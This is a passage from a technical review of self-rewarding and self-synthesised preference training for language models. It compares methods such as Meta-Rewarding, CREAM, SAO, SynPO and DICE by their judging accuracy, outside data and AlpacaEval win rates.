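The 13.6 points came indirectly from human preferences, because the researchers had filtered the judging examples by human rankings. The test pairs came from the same dataset, Open Assistant, so the model was learning to reproduce the kind of ranking they later tested it on.

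Yuan and colleagues also ran the loop without the judging examples. The model often ignored the required format, and most of the scores it gave were 4, so few answers differed enough in score to form a pair. The two rounds yielded 541 and 429 pairs, compared with thousands in the main experiment. The model still improved on its starting point but ended far behind the main version. This supports the claim that judging examples are not necessary, at least for a 70-billion-parameter model. The experiment does not show whether the shortfall came from worse labels or from fewer of them.

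The wording of the judging prompt mattered even more than the examples, since the multiple-choice version was only 26.6% accurate. Ties cannot fully explain that figure, because the model's ranking had a correlation of −0.18 with the human one, so it tended slightly to put the worse answer first. Yuan and colleagues think the model could not break the multiple-choice question into smaller ones. They compared the prompts on human-ranked answers, so human preferences also helped to choose the instructions.

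How a judge is asked to evaluate answers can matter for strong models too. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o agreed with people 32% of the time when it scored whole math solutions and 88% of the time when it compared two candidates for the next step of a solution.

### Teaching the judge with its own judgments

Yuan and colleagues' self-training rounds train the model to write answers but never to judge them. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds training for the judge. The researchers started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and first fine-tuned it lightly on Yuan and colleagues' judging examples. In each of four rounds, the model wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and scored every answer 11 times with the five-point prompt. The average scores determined the preference pairs for answers, as before. In the first two rounds,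 the model also produced preference pairs of judgments:

1. For each prompt, the researchers took the answer whose 11 scores varied most.
2. The model compared the judgments of that answer two at a time and named the one that applied the scoring rules better. It saw each pair in both orders, which makes up to 110 comparisons per prompt.
3. The wins and losses gave every judgment a rating, much like the Elo ratings of chess players.
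4. The highest-rated judgment became the chosen one and the lowest-rated the rejected one.

The researchers then used DPO to train the model on both kinds of pair. To keep answers from growing longer, they used the shortest answer scoring near the top as the preferred one and the longest answer scoring near the bottom as the rejected one.

The length-controlled win rate rose from 22.9% for the original model to 25.5% after training on the judging examples and 39.4% after four rounds. Plain self-rewarding with a similar length rule reached 35.5%, so most of the improvement did not depend on training the judge. The two methods were within a point of each other after the third round, and the larger gap appeared only in the fourth. On Arena-Hard, the final scores were 29.1% with judge training and 27.3% without, each with a margin of error of about two points.

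Judge training stopped after two rounds because the model had developed a strong bias toward high scores. When two judgments gave different scores, it preferred the one with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. This trained the model to give higher scores, and its average for a fixed set of answers rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. It also began to give scores such as 4.75, although the instructions ask for whole points, and this preserved some of the distinctions between good answers.

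### Labels that change from round to round

*CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) tested whether successive models rank the same answers in the same order. Its models, which have about 7 billion parameters, were poor at judging answers in writing, so the researchers ranked answers by DPO's implied reward, which measures how much more likely the model has become to produce an answer since training began. With plain self-rewarding on Llama-3, M1 and M2 agreed on the order of only 39% of answer pairs, compared with the 50% expected from two unrelated rankings.

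CREAM measures this agreement before each round and uses it to soften the labels. If $C$ is the share of pairs that the current and previous models put in the same order, averaged over all prompts, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = C\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_c, y_r) + (1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_r, y_c)$$

The second term is the DPO loss with the labels swapped. Together, the two terms are OSP's soft-preference loss with the same strength, $C$, for every pair. Because $C$ is an average, CREAM weakens training on every pair in the round when the judge is unstable, rather than only on the doubtful pairs.

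The researchers tested the models on five sets of science, common-sense and mathematics questions. With plain self-rewarding, Llama-3's average accuracy rose from 80.2% to 81.0% in the first round, then fell in every later round, to 68.6% after the fifth. With CREAM, accuracy peaked at 83.7% after the third round and was still 82.7% after the fifth. This comparison is more useful than most because stopping after two rounds, as the original experiment did, would have missed most of the decline.

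The weaker Llama-2 gained much less. Two rounds of plain self-rewarding lowered its average from 49.4% to 40.1%, while CREAM raised it to 50.5%. Using an outside reward model, together with the correct answers to the training questions, gave 59.4%. For Llama-3, CREAM did slightly better than this outside judge. Softer labels can thus prevent much of the damage from a poor judge, but they do not make up for its lack of judging ability.

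Wang, He and colleagues also prove that a version of the loop converges. In the proof, the model picks the labels that best fit its current preferences and then trains to fit those labels, so the loss never rises. The proof does not establish whether the labels are right. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) gives broader guarantees for repeated rounds, but its reward is an answer's log-probability rather than a written score.

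CREAM compares two successive models, while Zhou and colleagues compare the same model's written verdicts with its DPO-implied rewards. In their rerun of self-rewarding with Mistral-7B, the two disagreed on about half of the answer pairs, and further training did not help. Guessing by at least one of them would produce that rate of disagreement. On a public test of judging, the written verdicts that named a winner were about 50% accurate, compared with about 60% for Mistral-7B-Instruct.

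Their remedy, self-consistent internal rewards, uses both judges at every training step. DPO trains only on pairs where the judges agree, and an extra loss reduces the gap between their preference probabilities. To make the written verdict less sensitive to wording and order, the method averages it over two judging prompts, each with the answers in both orders. After three rounds, the length-controlled win rate of Mistral-7B had risen from 10.8% to 24.9%, whereas with plain self-rewarding it was almost unchanged at 10.7%. The method raised Mistral-7B-Instruct from 22.1% to 35.0%, with almost no gain in the last round.

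Both judges can make the same error, and the extra loss rewards their agreement even when they are wrong. On the public test, though, the labels on which both judges agreed were more accurate than either judge alone.

### Answers that grow too similar

Even a stable and accurate judge needs answers that differ in quality. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tracked the chosen and rejected answers over four rounds with Llama 3.1 8B. The gap between their scores from an outside judge, GPT-4o-mini, shrank to about a ninth of its original size. The rejected answers had improved along with the chosen ones, so the model had less and less to learn from each pair.

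When the chosen and rejected answers are nearly the same, DPO's updates for the two nearly cancel. Wang, Wang and colleagues derive a bound on the update that shrinks to zero as the model's internal representations of the answers converge, and they describe the result as a collapse of training. In their experiments, however, training slowed but did not stop. The length-controlled win rate of plain self-rewarding rose from 13.3% after the first round to 17.0%, 17.5% and 19.9% after the next three.

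Temporal Self-Rewarding maintains a quality gap between the chosen and rejected answers in two ways. For the rejected answer, it uses the lowest-scoring answer from the original fine-tuned model, unless the current model has written a worse one. For the chosen answer, it trains a temporary model one step ahead, has it write new answers, and uses the best of them if the current model scores it higher than its own answers. The extra model doubles the training in each round, so the researchers compared two rounds of their method with four of plain self-rewarding. The table gives length-controlled win rates from each method's best round.

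| Model | After fine-tuning | Plain self-rewarding | Temporal Self-Rewarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.0% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.7% | 19.9% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20.0% | 35.6% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.5% | 21.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 12.7% | 25.5% | 30.6% |

Most of the gain comes from the old rejected answers. With those alone, Llama 3.1 8B reached 25.7% after four rounds.

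These results also replicate plain self-rewarding on five newer models, four of which improve substantially even after correcting for length. Mistral 7B gains almost 13 points, although Zhou and colleagues found no lasting gain with a model of the same family and size. The two setups differ in several ways, including the number of answers per prompt and the judging examples, so it is hard to say which result is more typical. Picking the best round by its benchmark score also inflates the scores of every method in the table.

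### Judging one step at a time

Zhang and colleagues tried to fix self-rewarding for mathematics, where a single score for a long solution shows little about which step went wrong. Their model writes six candidates for the next step, compares them in pairs, and continues from the one with the most wins. The best and worst candidates form a preference pair, and DPO trains the model on these pairs of steps instead of on whole answers. If all the candidates tie, the model goes back one step and tries again.

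Three rounds of training with step-by-step judging raised Qwen2.5-Math-72B's average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 55.9% to 60.6%. With whole-solution judging, the average rose from 57.1% to 58.7% in the first round but fell to 55.8% after the third. The 7B model gained 4.4 points with step-by-step judging and 1.2 with whole-solution judging.

Two of the benchmarks are small competitions with 30 and 40 problems. Eight more correct answers on these account for almost four points of the 72B model's 4.7-point gain. On MATH, a much larger set, the 72B model gained one point and the 7B model gained 3.8. The evidence of improvement is therefore stronger for the smaller model, though the researchers describe the larger model's gains as more stable.

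### What still came from outside

The successors change how the model uses its judgments, but they still rely on outside data, some more heavily than the original experiment did.

| Method | Before self-training | During self-training |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-Rewarding | An instruction-tuned model, plus judging examples filtered by human rankings | 20,000 prompts written by Llama 2-Chat 70B |
| CREAM | About 3,400 human-written examples | 21,000 prompts, mostly from the training sets of the five tests |
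| Self-consistent internal rewards | 5,000 examples from the Alpaca dataset, the LIMA dataset and 2,000 judging examples | 4,000 Alpaca prompts per round |
| Temporal Self-Rewarding | 5,000 example answers and 1,871 judging examples checked and explained by GPT-4o | 20,000 prompts from existing datasets |
| Process-based self-rewarding | 28,889 worked solutions, divided into steps by OpenAI's o1, and about 4,200 judging examples from o1 | 2,400 existing mathematics questions |

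CREAM is the only one of these methods that uses no judging examples, because it never asks the model for a written verdict. However, its Llama-3 model solved 78% of the GSM8K problems before this training, which suggests it was an instruction-tuned version. If so, its developer may already have trained it on human preferences.

The process-based method relies most on outside judges. To make the judging examples, Zhang and colleagues trained a separate 72B model on PRM800K, a dataset of labelled reasoning steps, and used it to find good and bad steps. They then used o1 to compare the steps and kept the cases where its judgments matched the 72B model's. Self-training began only after the main model had learned from these examples.

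### Does the judge keep improving?

Three of these papers measured judge accuracy before and after each stage, so we can check whether Yuan and colleagues' small gain from self-training is typical.

| Model and method | Without judging examples | With them | After the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, self-rewarding | 65.1% | 78.7% | 81.7% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, self-rewarding | 62.8% | 63.2% | 61.5% |
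| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta-Rewarding | 62.8% | 63.2% | 63.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, process-based | 57.2% | 92.8% | 92.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B, process-based | 73.4% | 95.6% | 95.6% |

The Llama figures measure agreement with human rankings, while the Qwen figures measure agreement with labels from o1 and the separate 72B model, on pairs made the same way as the training examples. The Qwen figures therefore don't measure accuracy against human experts. On these measures, only Llama 2 70B was a more accurate judge after self-training than before.

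In the Meta-Rewarding run, the judge's agreement with people rose to 66.6% after the second round, then fell once judge training stopped. The researchers suspect that the judge had adapted to the model's own answers, which no longer resembled the human-written ones in the test. They also report better agreement with GPT-4 on answers from the original model. On a fixed set of 170 pairs, though, the final judge agreed with GPT-4 57.4% of the time, compared with 56.0% for the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

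The judging examples that greatly helped Llama 2 70B barely helped Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Perhaps an instruction-tuned model can already respond to a judging prompt, as Zhai and colleagues' claim would suggest. But the Llama-3 experiment also used a learning rate about a hundred times lower and counted ties as half right.

The models' answers often improved while their judging barely did. A judge of constant quality can still be useful for several rounds, because each round gives it new answers to judge. A fixed outside judge can also work. When Wang, Wang and colleagues replaced the self-judge with Auto-J, a model built for evaluation, the 6B version gave about the same results and the 13B version gave clearly better ones. Yuan and colleagues did not run their loop with M1 as a frozen judge, so their results don't directly show how much retraining the judge contributed.

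The most recent results are mixed. In *J-Zero*, the judge's average accuracy on RM-Bench, a public test for reward models, rose from 92.6% to 94.0% as it adapted to the model it was judging. Accuracy rose from 85.1% to 89.9% on the hardest pairs and fell slightly on the easy ones. This suggests that even a strong judge can improve at close comparisons, which matter most once answers are already good.

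*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) tested Gemma-3-12B on GSM8K. After one round of training on the model's own verdicts, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from about 65% to between 81% and 86% in three of five runs, but the share that were correct stayed at about 24%.

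## Generating the prompts as well as the answers and labels

Most of the methods so far took their prompts from existing datasets or from another model. A model that trains with no outside data during the loop has to write the prompts too. In *Aligning Large Language Models via Fully Self-Synthetic Data*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2025) tried this with two assistant models, Google's Gemma-2-9B-it and Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In their method, Self-Alignment Optimization (SAO), a single model writes the prompts, answers them and judges the answers.

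### One prompt per persona

A model that gets the same request for a new prompt thousands of times tends to repeat itself. SAO varies the request with personas, which are short descriptions of possible users. They come from Persona Hub, a collection that other researchers built automatically from web data. For each persona, the procedure has four steps:

1. The model reads the description, for example a political analyst who specialises in El Salvador, and guesses a specific prompt that this person might write. Each persona yields only one prompt.
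2. The model writes two answers.
3. The same model ranks the two answers by relevance, accuracy, completeness and clarity. It has to name a winner.
4. The ranked pair joins the training set.

The model then trains once on all the pairs, 60,000 in the main experiment. The starting model labels all the pairs before training begins, so the judge does not change during training.

In one published example, the model used the persona of the new general counsel of a company called TurpCo Industries to write a prompt requesting a detailed report on the company's legal risks. The prompt contains no facts about the company. The judge can compare how plausible and well organised two reports are, but it has almost no facts to check them against.

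### The SimPO loss

SAO replaces DPO with a loss from *SimPO* (2024). In the notation used earlier, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log\pi_\theta(y_c) - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log\pi_\theta(y_r) - \gamma\right)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. DPO uses an answer's total log-probability, which falls with every extra token. SimPO uses the average per token, so a long answer does not look unlikely just because it is long. SimPO also has no reference model, and it adds a margin, $\gamma$, to the lead that the chosen answer needs.

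Suppose the chosen answer has 600 tokens and a log-probability of −240, and the rejected one has 400 tokens and a log-probability of −152. The averages per token are −0.40 and −0.38. Yin and colleagues set $\beta$ to 10 and $\gamma$ to 3, so the term in brackets is −4.0 + 3.8 − 3 = −3.2, and the loss is 3.24. The loss falls to 0.693, the value at which DPO starts, only when the chosen answer's average is 0.3 higher than the rejected one's.

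Because the loss doesn't use a reference model, only the low learning rate and the single pass through the data limit how far the model moves from its starting point.

The choice of loss made a large difference. Before training, Gemma had a raw win rate of 39.3% on AlpacaEval 2. Training on the same self-generated pairs raised it to 49.8% with DPO, 67.3% with ORPO (another loss without a reference model) and 74.0% with SimPO. Yin and colleagues credit the length normalisation, because most of the self-generated answers are 400 to 800 words long. A better-tuned DPO run might have come closer to SimPO, but the one they report gained about 70% less.

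### Comparison with external labels

For comparison, Yin and colleagues list versions of the same two models that other researchers had trained with SimPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 prompts from existing sources. The labels for these versions came from other AI models, not directly from people. GPT-4 scored the answers in UltraFeedback, and the Gemma 2 experiments in *SimPO* used a separate reward model, ArmoRM, to rank newly generated answers. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2 from two evaluator models.

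| Model and measure | Before | Self-generated data | External labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, length-controlled, GPT-4 Turbo | 51.1% | 69.2% | 72.4% |
| Gemma, length-controlled, Qwen2-72B | 56.5% | 76.0% | 74.5% |
| Gemma, raw, GPT-4 Turbo | 38.1% | 66.0% | 65.9% |
| Llama, length-controlled, GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 33.3% | 53.7% |
| Llama, length-controlled, Qwen2-72B | 29.4% | 42.3% | 54.2% |
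| Llama, raw, GPT-4 Turbo | 22.6% | 39.0% | 47.5% |
| Llama, raw, Qwen2-72B | 29.2% | 49.1% | 45.9% |

The usual measure is the length-controlled win rate with GPT-4 Turbo as evaluator. On this measure, Gemma trained on self-generated data comes within about 3 points of the externally labelled version, while Llama falls about 20 points short of its own. This fits the claim that capable models can do without outside labels. Gemma's result also holds with Qwen2-72B as evaluator. Llama's shortfall is less certain, since it shrinks to 12 points with Qwen2-72B and disappears in that evaluator's raw win rate.

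On Arena-Hard, Gemma's score rose from 40.8% to 54.3% and Llama's from 20.6% to 28.1%. Gemma improved slightly on MT-Bench, but Llama did not.

Self-training had little effect on tests with known answers. Across six benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and mathematics, Gemma's average went from 74.3% to 74.4%, and Llama's stayed at 68.2%. The externally trained versions did worse. Gemma's average fell to 70.4%, mainly because it dropped 15 points on one common-sense test. Llama's average barely fell, but it lost 20 points on GSM8K. Yin and colleagues suggest this may be because external data doesn't match what a model can already do. The two sets of models also came from different training runs, so the labels may not fully explain the difference.

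The unchanged averages suggest that SAO mostly changes how the model presents what it knows. For example, in one published pair of answers to a request for famous actors who started on Broadway, the original Gemma named 10 people with a detail about each. After SAO, it named 33, sorted under headings. The new list includes Emma Stone and Scarlett Johansson as actors who succeeded on Broadway before they did in film, but both succeeded in film first. A reader who doesn't check the names might well prefer the longer list.

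### Replacing the model's labels with others

To test the self-judge, Yin and colleagues kept Gemma's prompts and answers and changed only the source of the labels. These runs used 10,000 pairs, with Qwen2-72B as the evaluator.

| Source of the labels | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.3% | 56.5% |
| Gemma itself | 74.0% | 70.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.5% | 71.5% |
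| GPT-4o | 52.8% | 63.4% |
| ArmoRM | 41.4% | not reported |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 34.4% | 58.4% |
| Random choice | 8.8% | not reported |
| Always the shorter answer | 3.3% | not reported |

The collapse with random labels shows that SAO's gain does not come simply from training on more of the model's own text. It also shows how much damage bad labels can do with this loss.

Surprisingly, GPT-4o gives worse labels than Gemma, a less capable model with 9 billion parameters. Length seems to explain much of this. Training on Gemma's labels gives a raw win rate 21 points higher than training on GPT-4o's, but the gap shrinks to 7 points after the length correction. On the corrected measure, GPT-4o-mini's labels do slightly better than Gemma's. Gemma may favour longer answers more than GPT-4o does. Yin and colleagues did not test always choosing the longer answer, which would have shown how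 much a rule based on length alone could achieve. They also do not report the length of the trained models' answers.

The chosen answers hardly differed in quality. Gemma's picks averaged 9.58 out of 10 for correctness, completeness, clarity, usefulness and relevance, compared with 9.55 for GPT-4o-mini's picks and 9.52 for GPT-4o's. Differences that small are unlikely to account for the 21-point gap in win rate. Self-preference bias, a model's tendency to favour its own writing, can't explain the gap either, because Gemma wrote both answers in every pair.

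Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Spread Preference Annotation*, offer another explanation for why outside labels can do worse. As a model trains, its answers move away from the ones that an external reward model learned to score, whereas a self-judge changes along with the model. In their experiments, labels from the external model PairRM did about as well as the self-judge's in the first round and fell behind in the second. This shift may matter over several rounds, but the labels in the table were all made before training. Gemma's answers might still have differed from the start from those ArmoRM learned to score. That explanation fits GPT-4o less well, because it is a general-purpose model.

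Gemma's own labels may also be easier for it to learn because they depend on features of the text that it can already detect. GPT-4o may prefer an answer because of a fact that Gemma hasn't learned, and such a label would act like noise in Gemma's training. Yin and colleagues do not test this.

The raw win rate of 41.4% for ArmoRM needs particular caution. In *SimPO*'s experiments, training the same Gemma model on ArmoRM's labels with the same loss gave 65.5% from the same evaluator, so ArmoRM's judgments can work well. One likely difference is how the answers were paired. *Self-Boosting Large Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure modelled on SimPO's that samples five answers and pairs the best with the worst. SAO writes only two answers and must label them even though they are often close in quality.

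The wording of the judging prompt mattered little, unlike in Yuan and colleagues' experiment. Leaving out any one of the four criteria lowered the raw win rate by at most 1.4 points, which is within the evaluation's margin of error. When the accuracy criterion was left out, the win rate fell by less than 0.1 points. Either Gemma considers accuracy without being told to, or accuracy has little influence on this benchmark.

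### A judge that helps one model but not another

After training on Llama's labels, Gemma had a lower raw win rate than before. Its length-controlled win rate rose by about 2 points with Qwen2-72B as the evaluator, but fell by 4 to 6 points with two of three other evaluators. When Gemma trained on its own labels, its length-controlled win rate rose by 4, 6 and 11 points with those three evaluators. The improvement from Gemma's own labels is therefore consistent across evaluators, although smaller than the 18 points in the main result.

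Yin and colleagues also trained Gemma on answers that Llama wrote and Gemma judged. Gemma then reached a raw win rate of 72.7% and a length-controlled win rate of 67.3%, nearly as good as with its own answers. The source of the labels mattered much more than the source of the answers. This is a little surprising, because answers from the current model were a clear advantage in OSP and SELF-JUDGE.

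Llama's judgments were good enough to improve Llama, but they improved Gemma little or not at all. Perhaps Llama can rank its own answers but not those of a stronger model. That would be a reason to retrain the judge along with the model. Training Llama on Gemma's labels would show how much of Llama's shortfall comes from poor judging, but Yin and colleagues do not report that experiment.

Model size alone does not determine whether SAO helps. Gemma-2-2B-it, which was already much better before training, rose from 38.1% to 46.2% on the length-controlled win rate, while the larger Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct fell from 21.9% to 20.1%, a change small enough to be chance.

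### How much the prompts matter

The personas prevented most of the repetition. Without them, 45.7% of Gemma's 10,000 prompts were repeats. Four versions of a request to summarise *Pride and Prejudice* appeared 744 times in total, and a story about an inventor who translates animal languages appeared 178 times. With personas, 0.7% were repeats, and those were cases where the model refused to write a prompt.

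Varied prompts also gave better results. The raw win rate was 72.3% with personas, 62.5% with the more repetitive prompts written without them, and 55.8% with prompts from UltraFeedback. Yin and colleagues point out that UltraFeedback contains mathematics and reasoning questions, which Gemma may answer and judge badly. A model that writes its own prompts may avoid such questions. This makes its labels more reliable but gives it less practice where it is weak, which may be one reason Gemma's mathematics did not improve. The persona prompts may also invite longer answers, which could have raised the win rate because this test does not correct for length.

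Dong and colleagues found a much smaller difference. After one round of their method, Llama 3 8B reached a length-controlled win rate of 24.3% with self-written prompts and 23.8% with UltraFeedback prompts. Their preference pairs come from rewriting answers rather than from the model's verdicts, so the small difference is consistent with the idea that self-written prompts help mainly because the model can judge the answers to them.

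### More data and a second round

Gemma's raw win rate was 74% with 10,000 pairs and about 72% with more data. The length-controlled rate kept improving, from 70.3% with 10,000 pairs to 76.0% with 60,000, so the saturation that Yin and colleagues describe applies only to the raw measure.

A second round had the opposite effect. The trained model generated a new dataset and trained on it, and the raw win rate rose from 74.1% to 86.5%. The length-controlled rate rose only from 70.3% to 74.1%, which is less than a single round with 60,000 pairs had achieved. Most of the second round's apparent gain probably comes from longer answers.

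### Rewriting answers instead of ranking them

Dong and colleagues also have the model write its own prompts, but their method, SynPO, does not use the model to judge which answer is better. They started with versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B that had been fine-tuned on ChatGPT dialogues. From each starting model they trained two helpers, using 18,000 UltraFeedback prompts with answers from GPT-4 Turbo as seed data.

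The first helper learns to reconstruct a seed prompt from two of its keywords and one irrelevant keyword, then writes new prompts from keywords in web pages. The second improves answers. Given a prompt and the current model's answer, it learns to produce GPT-4 Turbo's answer. For each new prompt, the improved answer becomes the chosen one, and an answer from the original model becomes the rejected one. A separate reward model keeps only pairs with a clear difference in score. In the Llama runs, this filter is ArmoRM, a reward model built on Llama 3, though Dong and colleagues call it "Llama3 itself".

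Four rounds of SynPO raised the length-controlled win rate from 6.6% to 34.0% for Mistral and from 5.4% to 32.1% for Llama. Self-rewarding, with the same seed data and judging examples from GPT-4 Turbo, reached 26.1% and 24.8%. But the seed data alone could produce much of SynPO's gain. Fine-tuning Llama directly on the GPT-4 Turbo answers and then using them as the chosen answers in preference training gave 24.6%. The self-generated data therefore added 7.5 points to the gain of about 19 from GPT-4 Turbo's answers.

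In *SGPO*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2025) use one model both to answer prompts and to improve the answers. They first trained it on about 7,000 prompts, for which GPT-4 Turbo supplied its own answers and careful rewrites of the model's answers. The model then rewrote its own answers to UltraFeedback prompts, and the researchers used DPO to train it to prefer the rewrites. Qwen2.5 7B reached a length-controlled win rate of 25.2%, compared with 9.2% for DPO on UltraFeedback's own pairs. For Llama 3 8B, the figures were 20.6% and 14.3%.

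SGPO uses no preference labels directly, but when the model rewrites an answer, SGPO shows it the answer that UltraFeedback marks as chosen based on GPT-4's scores. Outside preferences therefore still influence training by giving the model a good example to copy from. The rewriting also helps, since using the UltraFeedback answers themselves as the chosen ones gave Llama only 15.0%.

### Spreading a small set of labels

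Spread Preference Annotation (SPA), Kim and colleagues' method, uses outside prompts but fewer outside labels. Mistral 7B first trains with DPO on 2,000 labelled pairs from UltraFeedback, 3.3% of the dataset. It then answers new UltraFeedback prompts and uses DPO's implied reward to label pairs of its own answers. The labels it is least sure of count slightly less in training.

Training on the 2,000 pairs alone raised the length-controlled win rate from 7.6% to 9.0%. Three rounds of self-labelling raised it to 15.4%, compared with 11.8% for a published model trained on all of UltraFeedback's labels. The seed labels most likely came from GPT-4, although Kim and colleagues describe them as human preferences. After two rounds, the win rate increased with the number of seed labels, from 10.4% with 0.8% of UltraFeedback's labels to 18.5% with 10%.

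SPA also works without seed labels, though the gain is small. Kim and colleagues compared Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 with its base model and chose the answer whose probability had increased more during instruction tuning. The length-controlled win rate rose from 10.1% to 11.6%. This version uses no new labels, but its preference signal comes entirely from Mistral AI's earlier training.

### Preference pairs without a judge

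Nam, Li and Jaques (2026), in *Maximizing Mutual Information Between Prompt and Response Improves LLM Performance*, build preference pairs without judging any answers. In their method, Mutual Information Preference Optimization (MIPO), the chosen answer is the model's answer to the prompt, and the rejected one is its answer to a different, random prompt. The model then trains on these pairs with standard DPO.

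The pairs look too easy to teach anything, since nearly any answer to the right question beats an answer to the wrong one. Nam and colleagues show what training on them rewards. The best way to tell which of two answers belongs to prompt $x$ is to compare their values of

$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ is the answer's average probability over all prompts. This quantity is the pointwise mutual information between prompt and answer. A stock reply that would suit any question has about the same probability with or without the prompt, so its reward is near zero. An answer that is likely only for this prompt has a high reward. DPO therefore moves the model from generic answers towards specific ones.

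The average accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on two sets of arithmetic problems and two sets of science questions rose from 37.7% to 45.3%. Fine-tuning on the model's own answers without the contrast lowered it to 35.5%, and reinforcement learning with the correct answers raised it to 47.6%. Stronger models gained less. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, went from 91.7% to 92.2%. The scores are the best from several ways of choosing the rejected answers, so they are somewhat inflated.

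In a second version of MIPO, the prompt comes with a description of the user. A request to explain random variables, for instance, might come from someone with a doctorate in mathematics or from a seventh-grader. The rejected answer ignores the description or fits a different user. Nam and colleagues compared MIPO with self-judging, a form of reinforcement learning in which a frozen copy of the model scored how well each answer suited the user. On PRISM, a dataset of conversations with people in 75 countries, self-judging lowered the win rate of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct from 39% to 14%, while MIPO raised it to 60%. With the 7B model, self-judging raised the rate from 58% to 63%, while MIPO barely changed it. The two methods also differ in their training algorithm, and the 7B result comes from one run. Still, the reversal is consistent with the idea that self-judging needs a capable model.

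### The remaining outside inputs

All of these methods reduce the need for new preference labels, but they differ a lot in what else they bring in.

| Method | Starting model | Source of prompts | Outside help with answers or labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAO | Instruction-tuned Gemma 2 and Llama 3 | The model, guided by outside personas | None, apart from the written criteria |
| SynPO | Base models fine-tuned on ChatGPT dialogues | The model, guided by web keywords, after training on 18,000 outside prompts | 18,000 GPT-4 Turbo answers; a reward model to filter pairs |
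| SGPO | Base models fine-tuned on ChatGPT dialogues | UltraFeedback | GPT-4 Turbo answers and rewrites; a chosen answer for every prompt |
| SPA with seeds | Mistral 7B fine-tuned on ChatGPT dialogues | UltraFeedback | 2,000 labelled pairs |
| SPA without seeds | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | UltraFeedback | None, but the labels reflect earlier instruction tuning |
| MIPO | Instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models | Existing datasets | None for mathematics and science; user descriptions from GPT-4o for personalisation |

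SAO comes closest to meeting the stricter reading, under which no outside data enters during the loop. It falls short because it uses an outside persona to generate each training prompt. The personas contain no answers or preferences, but they supply the variety that Gemma could not produce alone.

SAO probably doesn't meet the strictest reading of "without outside data", which also rules out human preference data in the starting model's earlier training. Developers normally use such data to train instruction-tuned models like these two, and that training may explain much of Gemma's success as its own judge. Yin and colleagues did not run SAO from a base model.

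## Reading preferences from the model's own probabilities

Small models and base models often judge answers poorly when they have to write out a judgment. Their probabilities may still favour better answers, and several methods read preferences directly from those probabilities. OSP does this in part, using the probability of the letter "A".

### The reward that DPO leaves behind

CREAM and Spread Preference Annotation labelled pairs with the implicit reward that Rafailov and colleagues derived, which measures how far DPO has raised an answer's probability. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, built a method called DICE around it. The score of an answer is

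$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \alpha\,|y|$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the DPO-trained model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same model before DPO, and $|y|$ is the answer's length in characters. Without the length penalty, the chosen answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. Chen and colleagues set $\alpha$ so that the average difference is close to zero.

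Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, $\alpha$ is 0.002, and DPO has raised the log-probability of a 1,500-character answer from −310 to −270 and that of a 500-character answer from −125 to −100. The length penalty lowers their scores from 4.0 and 2.5 to 1.0 and 1.5, respectively, so the shorter answer becomes the chosen one.

The experiments started from Zephyr 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B, both of which other researchers had already trained with DPO on UltraFeedback. In each of two rounds, the model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a pair for further DPO training. The standard version of DICE also replays some of the original UltraFeedback pairs so the model does not forget what it learned from them. Chen and colleagues call these pairs human preferences, although GPT-4 scored the answers in UltraFeedback. Runs without replay test whether the loop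 still needs outside preferences. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 from the better of the two rounds.

| Pairs used for training | Zephyr 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 12.7% | 18.2% |
| Original pairs only | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| Self-labelled pairs only | 18.9% | 26.9% |
| Both | 20.7% | 27.6% |

Self-labelled pairs alone gave about three quarters of Zephyr's gain and more than nine tenths of Llama's. On Arena-Hard, Llama scored 39.1% with or without replay, up from 22.3%. Replay mattered more for Zephyr, which did not improve in the second round without it. The length penalty mattered more than replay. Without either, Zephyr reached only 13.3% in the first round.

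So a DPO-trained model can keep improving for a round or two without further outside preferences. It still needs the earlier ones, because the implicit reward measures how training on them changed the model. In a third round, the win rates fell to 14.0% and 20.6%, even with replay.

DICE did better than having the same models write scores using Yuan and colleagues' five-point prompt, which gave at best 15.4% for Zephyr and 21.8% for Llama. On 500 pairs of Zephyr's answers, the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o 69.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% for a separate reward model that Chen and colleagues trained on the same UltraFeedback data.

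### The probability of "yes"

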